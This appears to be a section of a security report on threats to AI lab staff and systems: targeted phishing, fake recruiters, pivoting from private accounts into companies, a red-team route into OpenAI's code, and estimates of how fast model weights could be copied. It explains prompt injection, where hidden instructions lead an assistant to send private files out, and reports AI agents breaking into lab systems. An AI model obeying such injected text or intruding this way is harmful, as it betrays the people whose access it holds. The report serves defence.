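In May 2024 a hacking group emailed fewer than ten people, all of whom appeared to have direct ties to one leading US AI organisation. The email security company Proofpoint reported the campaign in its *Security Brief* but did not name the organisation. That October, OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) revealed that the group had targeted OpenAI employees at both their work and personal email addresses.

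The sender used a free email account and posed as a ChatGPT user who wanted help with problems, supposedly described in an attached archive. If an employee opened the file inside the archive on a Windows computer, a document listing plausible ChatGPT error messages appeared while malware called SugarGh0st installed itself in the background. The attackers could then record keystrokes, take screenshots, run commands and copy files. On Lena's home computer, that would give them the contents of her browser profile and every password she typed.

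None of this was technically advanced, but the pretext suited the targets. People who work on a popular product hear from users with problems, and a helpful employee might open the file to see what had gone wrong. Proofpoint noted that almost all recipients in the group's campaigns had email addresses that appeared to be public.

Proofpoint thought the group probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, because it chose so few targets and showed an interest in "technical personnel". The evidence that the group was Chinese came mainly from Chinese-language traces in its malware, and Proofpoint had nothing to strengthen that attribution. OpenAI later called the group a suspected China-based adversary. Proofpoint also pointed out that Reuters had reported on May 8 that the US was working to limit Chinese access to generative AI, but this news can hardly have prompted the campaign,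 because Proofpoint first saw the malicious file the same day.

It is less clear what happened at the personal addresses. OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside tip and contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted. It found that its existing controls had kept the emails from reaching their "corporate emails". Later in the same account, OpenAI claims more broadly that it blocked the emails before they reached "employee inboxes", and it describes the attempts as failed.

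The narrower claim is more reliable. OpenAI's filters protect its own mail system, so they could not have stopped a message to an employee's Gmail address. Only Gmail's filter and then the employee's judgement could have done that. OpenAI may have asked about private inboxes when it contacted people, and it probably would not have said the attempts failed if someone had reported an infection. But it doesn't mention checking anyone's home computer, and the attackers had good reason to keep the malware hidden.

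OpenAI's account therefore shows that the emails to work addresses failed, but not whether any emails reached private inboxes or whether anyone opened them. Most likely no harm came of the campaign, since the group had few targets and the malware could not have run on a phone or a Mac. Still, OpenAI could be confident only about the emails that went through its own systems.

### Fake recruiters

A job offer is another good pretext for reaching technical staff. Lena would not find it odd to hear from a recruiter she didn't know. She would probably reply from her private email, and she might not want to ask her employer's security team whether the offer was real. Applicants for programming jobs often have to take a coding test, so she might run a stranger's code on her home computer without thinking the request unusual.

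North Korean groups do this on a large scale. TechSpot's *Hackers use fake coding tests to infect 30,000 devices* reports that government agencies have warned about a group they call WaterPlum, whose targets include software engineers, web designers and cryptocurrency workers. The group stole about $10 million in cryptocurrency, or roughly $330 per infected device, so most victims probably had little to take. *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another group, probably also North Korean, was sending developers fake coding tasks in June 2026. *North Korean phishing scheme targets hundreds of workers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) puts the number of targets in the hundreds.

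These groups mostly want cryptocurrency, but a device infected for that purpose can also hold a work password. Other fake recruiters choose people by employer, which is closer to what a lab should expect. TechRadar's *This North Korean recruitment scam was so convincing it even fooled Google* describes how the North Korean group Lazarus used fake job offers and infected PDFs against defence and aerospace firms.

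No public report names a frontier lab employee as the victim of a fake recruiter, but SweetSpecter's operators seem to have considered the tactic. OpenAI traced ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as their campaign and found that someone had asked the chatbot for variations on a job-recruitment message.

### TA419 and the borrowed Anthropic name

In February 2026, an AI policy analyst at a US think tank received an email in the name of a senior Anthropic employee. It asked for feedback on the military's use of Claude, then a subject of public debate. The sender was a group that Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) calls TA419 and describes as aligned with China. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the group had been trying to steal logins from American and Japanese universities, law firms, think tanks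 and defence companies since at least April 2025.

From July 8 the group used the name of Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It then switched to Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign-policy expert. Markovic (2026), in *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*, sets out the steps:

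1. The first email contained no malicious link. It invited the target to join an invented advisory committee on AI policy, or to contribute to a Senate committee's report on AI export controls.
2. If the target replied, the group sent a shortened link that supposedly led to more information.
3. The link led to an imitation of OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage service, with a fake login window.
4. The window relayed the login to Microsoft, which let the attackers copy the session token.

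Attackers benefit from waiting for a reply before sending a link, because a mail filter has little to detect in a polite invitation and the target is expecting the link by the time it arrives. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, adds that some of the later messages carried infected files.

The group targeted fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations. A Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), identified one of them as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now heads a research centre on technology and democracy. Engler thought the email from "Parker" was slightly off, asked others in the field and found that the sender was an impostor. The real Parker knew of one other person who had received such a message. Nobody has said publicly whether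 any target gave up a login, and China has long denied carrying out cyber-espionage.

Proofpoint read the choice of targets as showing "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". That reading fits the targets, because people who work on regulation and export controls know a lot about what the government may do next and have few technical secrets to steal. Proofpoint's wording leaves open the possibility that the group also wants technology. The campaign is not evidence of an attack on Anthropic. The company's name was useful to the group because policy experts would answer a message that appeared to come from Anthropic.

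There is no sign that TA419 broke into an account belonging to Parker, Crebo-Rediker or the Anthropic employee. This was impersonation, so security keys on all of the employee's accounts would not have prevented it.

The method is common among state-backed groups, which Proofpoint regularly sees exploiting the trust that comes with a public profile. In July and August 2025, another China-aligned group posed as John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on competition with China. Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* (2026), on a separate set of China-linked phishing attacks, found that the attackers often impersonated the same person to several targets. If one target checks with the real person, that person can warn everyone else who might get a similar email.

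### Does AI make spear-phishing more effective?

SweetSpecter and TA419 had few targets, so they could write to each one with care. A language model might let attackers do the same for thousands of people. Researchers have tested this by sending people harmless phishing emails and counting how many click the link.

The first of these experiments, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), had 112 participants and found click rates of up to 44% for emails by GPT-4 and up to 79% for emails that people had designed using psychological techniques. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) then found no gap between automated emails and those by human experts. Among 101 people split into four groups, only 12% of those sent ordinary phishing emails clicked, compared with 54% of those sent emails by human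 experts. An automated tool that researched each person and wrote the email also got 54%, and the tool with some human help got 56%.

With about 25 people in each group, each of the higher figures could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that targeted emails work better than ordinary ones, but not that AI and experts are equally good. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the same work, reports that the tool's profiles of its targets were accurate in 88% of cases. It also estimates that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

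In the largest test so far, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its phishing training. For staff whose addresses appeared online, software searched for public information, wrote a short profile and then wrote an email based on it. About 10% of these people clicked, compared with roughly 4% of those who got a generic email. The researchers also wrote emails to 100 staff by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Of the 99 that arrived, 24 got a click.

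The study's main finding is that AI personalisation "almost triples" the click rate, but most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information, who may differ from the rest. Some staff with public information also received generic emails, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Public information about the recipient | Personalised by AI | Generic, written by AI | Generic, written by a person |
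|---|---|---|---|
| None found | not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Least | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Middling | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Most | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Among staff with public information, personalising the email multiplied clicks by about 1.5 to 2. This range is approximate because each figure for generic emails in the lower three rows comes from only about 100 emails.

The bottom row matters most for AI researchers, many of whom have papers, talks and profiles online. Personalisation hardly helped against the people with the most public information. They may have learned to be careful because they get more unsolicited email, or the software may have handled long inputs badly. Czybik and colleagues found that the profiles matched the source text less closely as the amount of information grew. They used small models that ran on their own computers, so if long inputs were the problem,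 a better model would remove much of this protection.

*AI Goes Phishing*, from BIFOLD, the institute where some of the researchers work, argues that the experiment probably understates the real effect, because the models were simple and the staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming. But the university let the emails past its spam filter, which real attackers can't count on. Even after clicking, a victim still has to enter a password or open a file for the attack to succeed.

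Each AI-personalised email cost about $0.03, so writing to all of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees would cost around $160. Writing those emails by hand, at seven minutes each, would take more than 600 hours. A group with ten targets would need just over an hour, and the hand-written emails worked better in this experiment. AI therefore helps most when an attacker doesn't mind which employee clicks, and least in campaigns like SweetSpecter's. It also exposes junior staff who weren't important enough for a spy to spend time on individually.

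### What would a hijacked account add?

In its email to the think tank, TA419 had to persuade the analyst that a senior Anthropic employee was writing from an unfamiliar address. If the group had taken over the employee's real account, the email would have come from the correct address, which would have reassured anyone who checked it. The sender's good record would also have made a mail filter less likely to flag the message.

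The attacker could also learn from old messages who the employee works with, what they are working on, and how the employee and their colleagues write to each other. They could reply in an existing conversation, perhaps with a link to a document the other person had asked for, and wouldn't need to invent a committee. Engler became suspicious because something about the email was wrong. An attacker who has read years of someone's sent mail should make fewer such mistakes.

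In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested how those details affect people's responses to phishing emails. They asked 180 working adults in the US about their jobs and had GPT-4o write phishing emails to each of them at four levels of detail. The first level named only the workplace, the second added the person's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the fourth added a coworker and a shared project. Participants rated how convincing each email was and chose what they would do with it, giving 1,436 ratings in total.

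Each extra level raised the odds that someone would choose to open the link by 28%. Over the three steps from lowest to highest, the odds roughly double (1.28³ ≈ 2.1), so a 10% chance of clicking would rise to about 19%. Participants who didn't choose to click were also less likely to report the more detailed emails and more likely to delete them. At a lab, the security team would then get fewer warnings.

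Accuracy mattered as well as detail. Participants became more suspicious when the email got a fact wrong or used a channel that the supposed sender wouldn't use. An outsider working from LinkedIn has to guess at some of these things, while someone with access to the mailbox can look them up. The participants knew the emails were fake and were only saying what they would do, so the figures don't predict real clicks. But a real mailbox holds far more than one coworker's name and one project.

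Takeover also defeats some checks that catch an impostor. If the analyst had sent a new email to the employee's known address, the real employee would have received it and exposed the fraud. After a takeover, the attacker could answer that email and delete it. Calling a number the analyst already had would work in both cases. A video call arranged by the sender is a weaker check, because attackers can fake it. The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) describes thefts in which hackers used deepfake video calls.

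Criminals already use stolen accounts to break into others. Microsoft has seen phishing campaigns spread from compromised accounts to other people and organisations, much as the WhatsApp hijackings did.

Impersonation will probably remain more common than account hijacking, since it requires almost no resources and an attacker can quickly try again under another name. It is often good enough for approaching strangers, who have no earlier messages for comparison. A hijacked account is most useful against people who already know and trust its owner. If the owner works at a lab, many of those people work there too.

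## How can one account open the way into company systems?

An attacker who controls one account or device can often get into another without sending a message to persuade anyone, because the first holds a password, key or permission that opens the second. Security researchers call this pivoting. Since 2022, attackers have pivoted from an employee's private accounts or home computer into at least four large companies. None of the four is an AI lab, but the attacks are unusually well documented. Cisco, Okta and LastPass published their own investigations, and the man who hacked Disney agreed to plead guilty.

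| Company | Where it began | What led to the company | What the attacker reached | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, 2022 | An employee's personal Google account | A work password that Chrome had copied there | The internal network, including the servers that manage staff logins | A security key for remote access |
| Okta, 2023 | Probably an employee's personal Google account or device | A support-system password saved there | Support files from 134 customers | No personal Google profiles on work laptops |
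| LastPass, 2022 | An engineer's home computer | The master password for the engineer's work vault | Backups of customers' password vaults | A work vault that opens only on company computers |
| Disney, 2024 | An employee's own computer | A Slack login in the employee's password manager | About 1.1 terabytes of internal messages and files | Slack logins that work only on company computers |

### Work passwords in a personal Google account

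In August 2022, Talos, the security research group at the networking equipment maker Cisco, published an account of a break-in that Cisco had discovered in May. The attacker first took over an employee's personal Google account, though Talos doesn't explain how. The employee had saved a Cisco password in Chrome and turned on syncing, which copies saved passwords to the user's Google account. The attacker could therefore get the work password without access to a Cisco computer.

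Cisco also asked employees to approve logins on their phones. The attacker sent repeated prompts and phoned the employee, posing as organisations the employee trusted, until the employee approved a login. The attacker then registered new devices that could approve later logins without the employee.

From there the attacker gained administrator rights and reached the servers that manage staff logins. Cisco's security team noticed the administrator logins and removed the attacker, who spent the following weeks trying to get back in. Talos reported that the attacker copied employee login data and the contents of one employee's cloud folder, which Cisco said were not sensitive. A security key would have protected Cisco even after the password leaked, because the employee would have had no prompt to approve.

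Okta sells login systems to other companies, so a break-in there can spread to its customers. An Okta employee had signed in to Chrome on a work laptop with a personal Google account, and Chrome saved the username and password of an Okta service account to that Google account. Service accounts are for software rather than people, so no employee would have received a prompt when someone else logged in. Okta concluded in its November 2023 report that the attacker most likely got the password by compromising the employee's personal Google account or a personal device, but it didn't establish which.

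From September 28 to October 17, 2023, the attacker could open files that customers had sent to Okta's support staff. Some contained session tokens, which the attacker used to hijack sessions at five customers. One of these customers, the password manager company 1Password, reported suspicious activity on September 29, but Okta took more than two weeks to trace the problem to the service account. Okta then blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on its laptops. If it had done so earlier, the password would not have reached the employee's private account.

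Both cases suggest that Lena's graph was missing an arrow from her private email to her saved work passwords. The graph already had one from her browser profile. If that email is a Gmail account and Chrome syncs her passwords to it, anyone who takes over the account may get the work passwords too.

| Starting point | Nodes reached without syncing | Nodes reached with syncing | Are the work passwords now within reach? |
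|---|---|---|---|
| Browser profile | 6 | 6 | Yes, as before |
| Phone number | 5 | 6 | Yes, for the first time |
| Private email | 4 | 5 | Yes, for the first time |

A SIM swap could do Lena a lot of harm even without syncing, but it could give the attacker her work passwords only if they sync to her Google account. Google may ask for a further check before it releases saved passwords to a new device, but Lena's employer can't rely on that, so the lab is safer if her work passwords are never saved there.

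### The home computer

LastPass makes a password manager, which keeps a user's passwords in an encrypted vault. In August 2022 an attacker used an employee's work laptop to steal source code and some encrypted company credentials. Only four engineers had the keys needed to use those credentials, and they kept the keys in their work vaults. The attacker then targeted one of the four at home.

According to LastPass's March 2023 report, the attacker exploited a flaw in media software on the engineer's home computer to install a program that recorded keystrokes. The program captured the master password for the vault when the engineer typed it. The UK's data protection regulator, which fined LastPass £1.2 million in December 2025, added that the attacker got past the second factor with a cookie that marked the computer as trusted, and that one master password opened both the engineer's personal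 and work vaults.

The keys in the work vault let the attacker copy backups of customer data, including customers' password vaults. The passwords in those vaults were encrypted, but the web addresses stored with them could be read. This second attack ran from August 12 to October 26. LastPass said the attack was hard to spot because the attacker used a real engineer's credentials, so the activity looked like normal work.

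LastPass sensibly let only four people hold the keys, so it had four people to protect instead of hundreds. But an attacker who learned who they were had only four home computers to try. A lab that restricts its most sensitive systems to a small team has the same problem, particularly if the team's names appear on its papers.

The Disney hacker was less selective. According to the Justice Department, in early 2024 Ryan Kramer of California uploaded malware disguised as an AI art program to GitHub and other sites. A Disney employee downloaded it that spring. The malware gave Kramer access to the employee's computer and to the account where the employee kept personal and work passwords, including one for Disney's Slack, which staff used for internal chat.

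Kramer downloaded material from thousands of Slack channels. In July he contacted the employee, pretending to belong to a Russian hacktivist group, and threatened to publish what he had. When the employee didn't reply, he released Disney's files together with the employee's own bank, medical and personal details.

An ordinary employee's Slack login gave Kramer access to thousands of channels without administrator rights. Disney could have limited the damage by giving each employee access to fewer channels. People who work on AI have more reason than most to try a new AI tool at home, so such a tool can serve as bait, as with the fake DeepSeek project on GitHub.

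Four cases can't show how often private accounts lead to company breaches. They are well known partly because the companies are large, and Verizon's figures suggest that attackers more often get in through software flaws. But work passwords on home computers are common. In its 2025 report, Verizon found that companies did not manage 46% of the infostealer-infected devices that had company logins on them.

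Two-factor login was in place in at least two of the cases, and it failed both times. Cisco's depended on an employee refusing a prompt, while LastPass's was set to trust the engineer's computer. Okta's service account had no individual user who could be prompted for a second factor. A lab therefore can't assume that a stolen work password is harmless just because staff use two-factor login.

### The xAI key on GitHub

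In 2025 an employee of the AI lab xAI made a company API key public in their GitHub repository, with no attacker involved. A program presents such a key instead of logging in. Krebs on Security reported in May that the key worked for at least 60 private models, including unreleased versions of xAI's chatbot Grok and models apparently customised with data from SpaceX and Tesla.

GitGuardian, a security company that scans GitHub for exposed keys, alerted the employee on March 2, but the key still worked on April 30, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. Someone took the repository down within hours. For about two months, anyone who found the key could have queried the private models. Such access is less serious than getting a copy of the weights, and nobody has shown that an outsider misused the key. In July, Krebs on Security reported a similar leak by a US government employee, whose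 key gave access to 52 xAI models.

The first alert went to the employee and seems to have prompted no action. Even if the employee never read it, xAI could have blocked this route into its systems by issuing keys that expire after a few days, or by cancelling any key that appeared on a public page.

### How Hacktron reached OpenAI's code

The best-documented case of pivoting at a frontier lab was a test by outsiders. On July 25, 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got from OpenAI's public help forum to its internal code. The route, as rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob describe in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), had four stages:

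1. The researchers gained control of the forum through a flaw in the software that processed uploaded images.
2. The forum let people log in with their OpenAI accounts. A weakness in OpenAI's sign-in system meant that whoever controlled the forum could also get into the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in there, and into their accounts on Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.
3. Some of those people worked at OpenAI, and the researchers took over several employees' accounts.
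4. At least one employee had connected Codex to the company's private code on GitHub. The researchers used that employee's Codex to open a pull request, which is a proposal to change the code.

The pull request was harmless. Trent says in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* that it concerned a README file, which normally describes a project. The researchers chose it because it let them prove they had access without reading anything sensitive. It doesn't show that they could have changed OpenAI's software, since someone at the company would normally have to accept the proposal first. But an account that can propose a change to private code can normally read that code too.

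Bradbury's (2026) *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* and CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* mention one employee's account, but the researchers say there were several. Both versions may be partly right, because the pull request needed only one account. Deutscher's (2026) *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* puts the events in June, but the researchers specifically dated them to July in their own log.

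| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 23 | The researchers start to examine how the forum handles images |
| July 25, 05:00–06:00 | They gain control of the forum |
| July 25, 08:00–10:00 | They report the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty programme |
| July 25, 13:30–15:30 | They enter employees' accounts, open the pull request, alert friends at OpenAI and stop testing |
| July 25, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side |
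| July 28 | Discourse, which makes the forum software, publishes a warning and a fix |
| September 1 | OpenAI pays a bounty of $6,500 |

The researchers began entering the employees' accounts several hours after their first report to OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed its fix between seven and nine and a half hours later, roughly 14 hours after that report. The response was fast, but it depended on the researchers telling OpenAI what they had done. There is no sign that OpenAI noticed by itself. Hacktron later tested the same image software at other companies and, according to Trent, claims that only Shopify detected anything.

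The attack took less than 72 hours, counting from July 23. A newcomer would have needed longer, because by then the team had spent a few months studying frontier AI companies and already suspected that control of the forum might lead to other OpenAI services.

According to Trent, Hacktron spent less than $3,000 on AI usage for its whole investigation of the image software, which also covered Slack, Meta and others. The OpenAI part must have cost less than that. The figure doesn't include the time of three skilled people.

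Anthropic's Claude did much of the technical work on the first stage. An older version, Opus 4.8, helped find the flaw but couldn't produce an attack that worked reliably. Anthropic released Opus 5 on the evening of July 24, and the researchers had a working attack by the next morning. Trent argues that people should blame OpenAI's sign-in system more than Claude, since the researchers chose the target and found the sign-in weakness themselves. He seems right about how far the attack got, because without that weakness the researchers would have controlled little more than a forum. But Claude made the first stage much faster, and other attackers can use similar models.

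OpenAI has not publicly described the sign-in weakness, according to The Hacker News, so the details come from Hacktron. In Trent's summary of Hacktron's findings, any other service that used the same OpenAI login could have been the starting point.

### Would more careful employees have helped?

Hacktron didn't phish anyone. The employees had used the real login button on their company's real forum, and those who had already logged in didn't have to click anything for the attack to work. A unique password, a passkey or a habit of checking web addresses would have made no difference. Employees could have stayed off the forum or refused to connect Codex to the code, but answering users and using the company's own coding tool are presumably part of the job.

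OpenAI could have broken the chain by keeping the forum's login separate from the accounts used for ChatGPT and Codex. Employees couldn't have made that change themselves.

These accounts also had standing access to company code, so the case provides little evidence about what an attacker could do with a researcher's private Gmail or X account that lacked such access. It provides much better evidence about a lab's own login system and about how useful an assistant account can be to an attacker.

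The repository was probably a valuable target. Deutscher relays a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed sources said it held OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". The pull request was number 1,186,742, and GitHub numbers pull requests and issues in a single sequence, so much of OpenAI's work must pass through that repository. This evidence doesn't show whether such access could also lead to model weights.

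The $6,500 bounty looks small next to that, and Trent contrasts it with what a hostile buyer might pay for the same access. The programme's scope partly explains the amount. OpenAI had explicitly excluded testing of the forum, and it said that the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". Companies have good reasons to exclude software that belongs to someone else, but attackers don't follow such rules, and in this case the forum was the way in.

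On November 2, OpenAI announced that the security firm Cathedral would help test its defences and that it was improving its bounty programme. The top payment is now $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is about 26 times what Hacktron received, but the maximum is for exceptional critical findings, and the same report might still earn less than the maximum. Four days later, OpenAI said it would also work with Hacktron. *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the aim as checking whether OpenAI's systems are secure when they interact with outside services.

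Criminals have also reached OpenAI's internal code by a different route. In May 2026, attackers planted malware in TanStack, a widely used set of software components. The Hacker News reported that it infected two employees' devices in OpenAI's corporate environment. The malware then got into some of the internal code repositories the employees could open and searched them for credentials. OpenAI said the attackers copied only a limited amount of credential material and did not compromise user data, production systems or intellectual property.

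The devices were part of OpenAI's corporate environment, so the attackers didn't get in through a private account. But the incident shows that malware on an employee's device can reach whatever that employee can. A home computer with the same access to the code would have been just as useful to the attackers and harder for OpenAI to isolate.

### Why do AI assistants concentrate access?

An AI assistant is more useful at work if it can read the code, follow the team's chat and search email, but it needs permission for each service. Anyone who takes over the assistant account gets all those permissions at once. rootxharsh and colleagues reached only GitHub, but they noted that people also connect Slack and email to ChatGPT and Codex.

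The scoring rules from the start of the report make the effect easy to see. Suppose that a lab protects its code with a security key, which rates 3, and that an employee connects an assistant whose login needs only a password, which rates 1. An attacker can now get to the code by either route:

- Code without the assistant: 3
- Code with the assistant: min(3, 1) = 1
- Code after the employee adds a security key to the assistant: min(3, 3) = 3

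The sign-in weakness at OpenAI added another route, through the forum. The score was then the lowest of three numbers, which was the forum's, so stronger logins on GitHub and ChatGPT could not have raised the score.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale at home. Lena's assistant can read her cloud drive, so it reaches one other node on her graph. If she also lets it read her private email, it reaches four: the email, the drive, and the X and GitHub accounts whose reset links arrive by email. Even read-only access would be enough to get those links, unless the assistant's maker has blocked it from seeing such messages.

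Assistants also save an intruder work. Kramer took 1.1 terabytes from Disney's Slack and would then have had to search it. Someone who controls a connected assistant can ask it to find and summarise the relevant documents, and so take far less data. This may also look normal in the company's logs, because the assistant reads the connected services for the employee every day. These advantages are plausible, but no public case shows an attacker using an assistant this way at a lab.

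Some assistants can also take actions. Codex opened Hacktron's pull request when instructed, so an attacker with a similar account could try to add a harmful change to the code unnoticed. Other safeguards would still apply, such as a colleague's review.

Attackers can get into an assistant account without its password by stealing a login token. In June 2026, The Hacker News reported on a tool that let programmers use Codex remotely. The tool worked as advertised and had more than 29,000 downloads a week, but for a month it had also been sending users' Codex login tokens to the attacker's server. The code on its GitHub page was clean, so reading it there would not have revealed the theft. Download counts include repeat and automated downloads, so the number of victims was probably much lower.

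Researchers have found other routes in the products themselves:

- A flaw in Codex let an attacker steal the tokens that it used to access GitHub. CSO Online's *OpenAI patches twin leaks as Codex slips and ChatGPT spills* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had fixed it.
- A flaw called AgentForger affected ChatGPT's tool for building AI agents at work. If an employee clicked one genuine-looking ChatGPT link, the attacker could create a new agent with that employee's access and with the usual approval steps switched off. OpenAI had fixed this by June 8, 2026.

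Security researchers reported both flaws to OpenAI, and neither is known to have harmed anyone. As in the Coyier case, neither a passkey nor checking the web address would have helped against AgentForger.

An attacker can also give instructions to the assistant without taking over the account. In a prompt injection attack, they hide instructions, such as an order to send private files to an outside address, in a web page, email or document that the assistant will read. The assistant may follow them using whatever permissions its owner has granted. In July 2026 OpenAI said its earlier models were "highly vulnerable" to such attacks by GPT-Red, a model it had built to find prompt injections. It used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 to resist them better.

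That training reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. OpenAI also offers a setting called Lockdown Mode, which limits the damage by restricting the assistant's connections to the web and to other services. The company began rolling it out to personal ChatGPT accounts in June. Users who turn it on lose some features, so a researcher who wants an assistant mainly because it can search everything may well leave it off.

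Old connections are another problem, because people rarely go back and remove them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, writes in *The Defender's Window* that AI models make "forgotten permissions" easier to find and exploit. His example is an incident in which a group of AI agents broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and then into the live systems of Hugging Face, partly by using user account credentials. Attackers might once have overlooked a permission that an employee granted for a weekend project and forgot, but they are less likely to miss it with software that can test every permission it finds.

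An intruder can also add their own connection. Many work services let people log in through an outside account, such as a Google or Apple account. Obsidian Security, which sells protection for such services, found that attackers could use this feature to keep access to a victim's account, and that former employees could use it to get back into company systems. The company lists OpenAI, Slack and Notion among the services affected. After a takeover, an employee needs to check the account's outside logins as well as its approved apps.

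## Could this lead to stolen model weights or research secrets?

A hijacked account could plausibly expose research secrets, sometimes without the attacker having to break into anything else. Stealing model weights is much harder, because the files are huge and labs keep them behind further controls. Hacktron got into OpenAI's internal code through employees' accounts, but nothing public shows that it could have reached the weights.

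### Why do secrets leak so easily?

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, consulted 20 experts for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which examines how attackers could steal the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. Some of the most valuable ideas can be stated very briefly. The experts said that even the attention mechanism, which is central to today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

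Research secrets also exist in many places. Researchers keep code and notes on their own devices, send each other attachments, and write drafts of talks and papers. A lab can keep its weights on a few servers, but its researchers have to discuss their methods to do their jobs. If Lena has told a colleague on Signal which experiments failed, an attacker who links a device to her account can read those messages.

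The experts thought even the weakest class of attacker could use several methods on RAND's list, including tricking staff and using exposed credentials. RAND defines that class as roughly one person with limited professional skills, a few days and up to $1,000. These ratings are opinions about what is feasible, so they don't measure how often anyone steals secrets this way.

An AI assistant can make the problem worse if it has wider access than the person using it. An attacker with a junior employee's account might then get answers based on code that the employee isn't allowed to open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier labs are increasingly worried about this.

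A stolen training method is worth little to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply it, unless they can sell it to someone who has them. For a well-equipped rival, a method can be worth more than one model's weights, because it can improve every model the rival trains afterwards. One of RAND's examples is training a model on human ratings of its answers. A rival that had learned this method before it became public could have used it on each new model.

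Most secrets lose value over time. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a secret that doubled a lab's efficiency would be worth roughly eight months of the field's ordinary progress. Old messages are therefore less useful than recent ones for stealing methods, although they still help with spear-phishing.

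### Two intrusions into internal messages

In early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed the company's products and technologies. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, which relays a New York Times report from July 2024, says the intruder took details about the design of OpenAI's technologies. The intruder apparently got no training data, algorithms, results or customer data.

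OpenAI told its staff and board that April. It didn't tell the public, on the grounds that the intruder had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be an individual without government ties. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked there at the time, worried that a state such as China could have got in just as easily.

It is hard to judge how much OpenAI lost. "Details about the design" could mean anything from product plans to a useful research idea, since someone can explain an algorithm in a forum post without attaching the code. OpenAI had not confirmed the incident when ITPro wrote about it.

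The second case was a test. On October 26, 2026, the security firm Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems through third-party business software in under 12 hours. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Cathedral's draft report lists what the agents reached, including meeting transcripts, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

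Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had got into a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic user account records. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day.

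The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the national security implications and broke the rules of its testing programme by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible. Both have a stake in how serious it appears. Cathedral is a new security company, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*).

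The 12 hours also leave out the several days that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had already spent trying and failing to break into the company's software directly. If so, Anthropic had protected its own software better than the business tools around it, where the agents found the Slack messages. Anthropic's list of what stayed safe doesn't include research discussed in Slack, so its statement and Cathedral's claim could both be true.

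Neither intrusion is known to have begun with a personal account. Nobody has said publicly how the 2023 intruder got in, and Cathedral has not named the software it used. The cases still show that an attacker can find information about a lab's technology in ordinary work messages without access to the weights.

### How long would it take to copy the weights?

The size of a set of weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Labs rarely publish these numbers for their best models, so take an invented model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. That comes to a trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte. Network speeds are in bits, and there are eight bits in a byte:

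- At 100 megabits per second: 8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours
- At 1 gigabit per second: 8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

A lab can make this much slower by limiting how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights. The table compares the weights with a 10-megabyte folder of research notes and code, under a limit of 1 gigabyte a day.

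| Connection or limit | Weights (1 terabyte) | Notes and code (10 megabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 0.8 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 0.08 seconds |
| Limit of 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days | 1% of one day's allowance |

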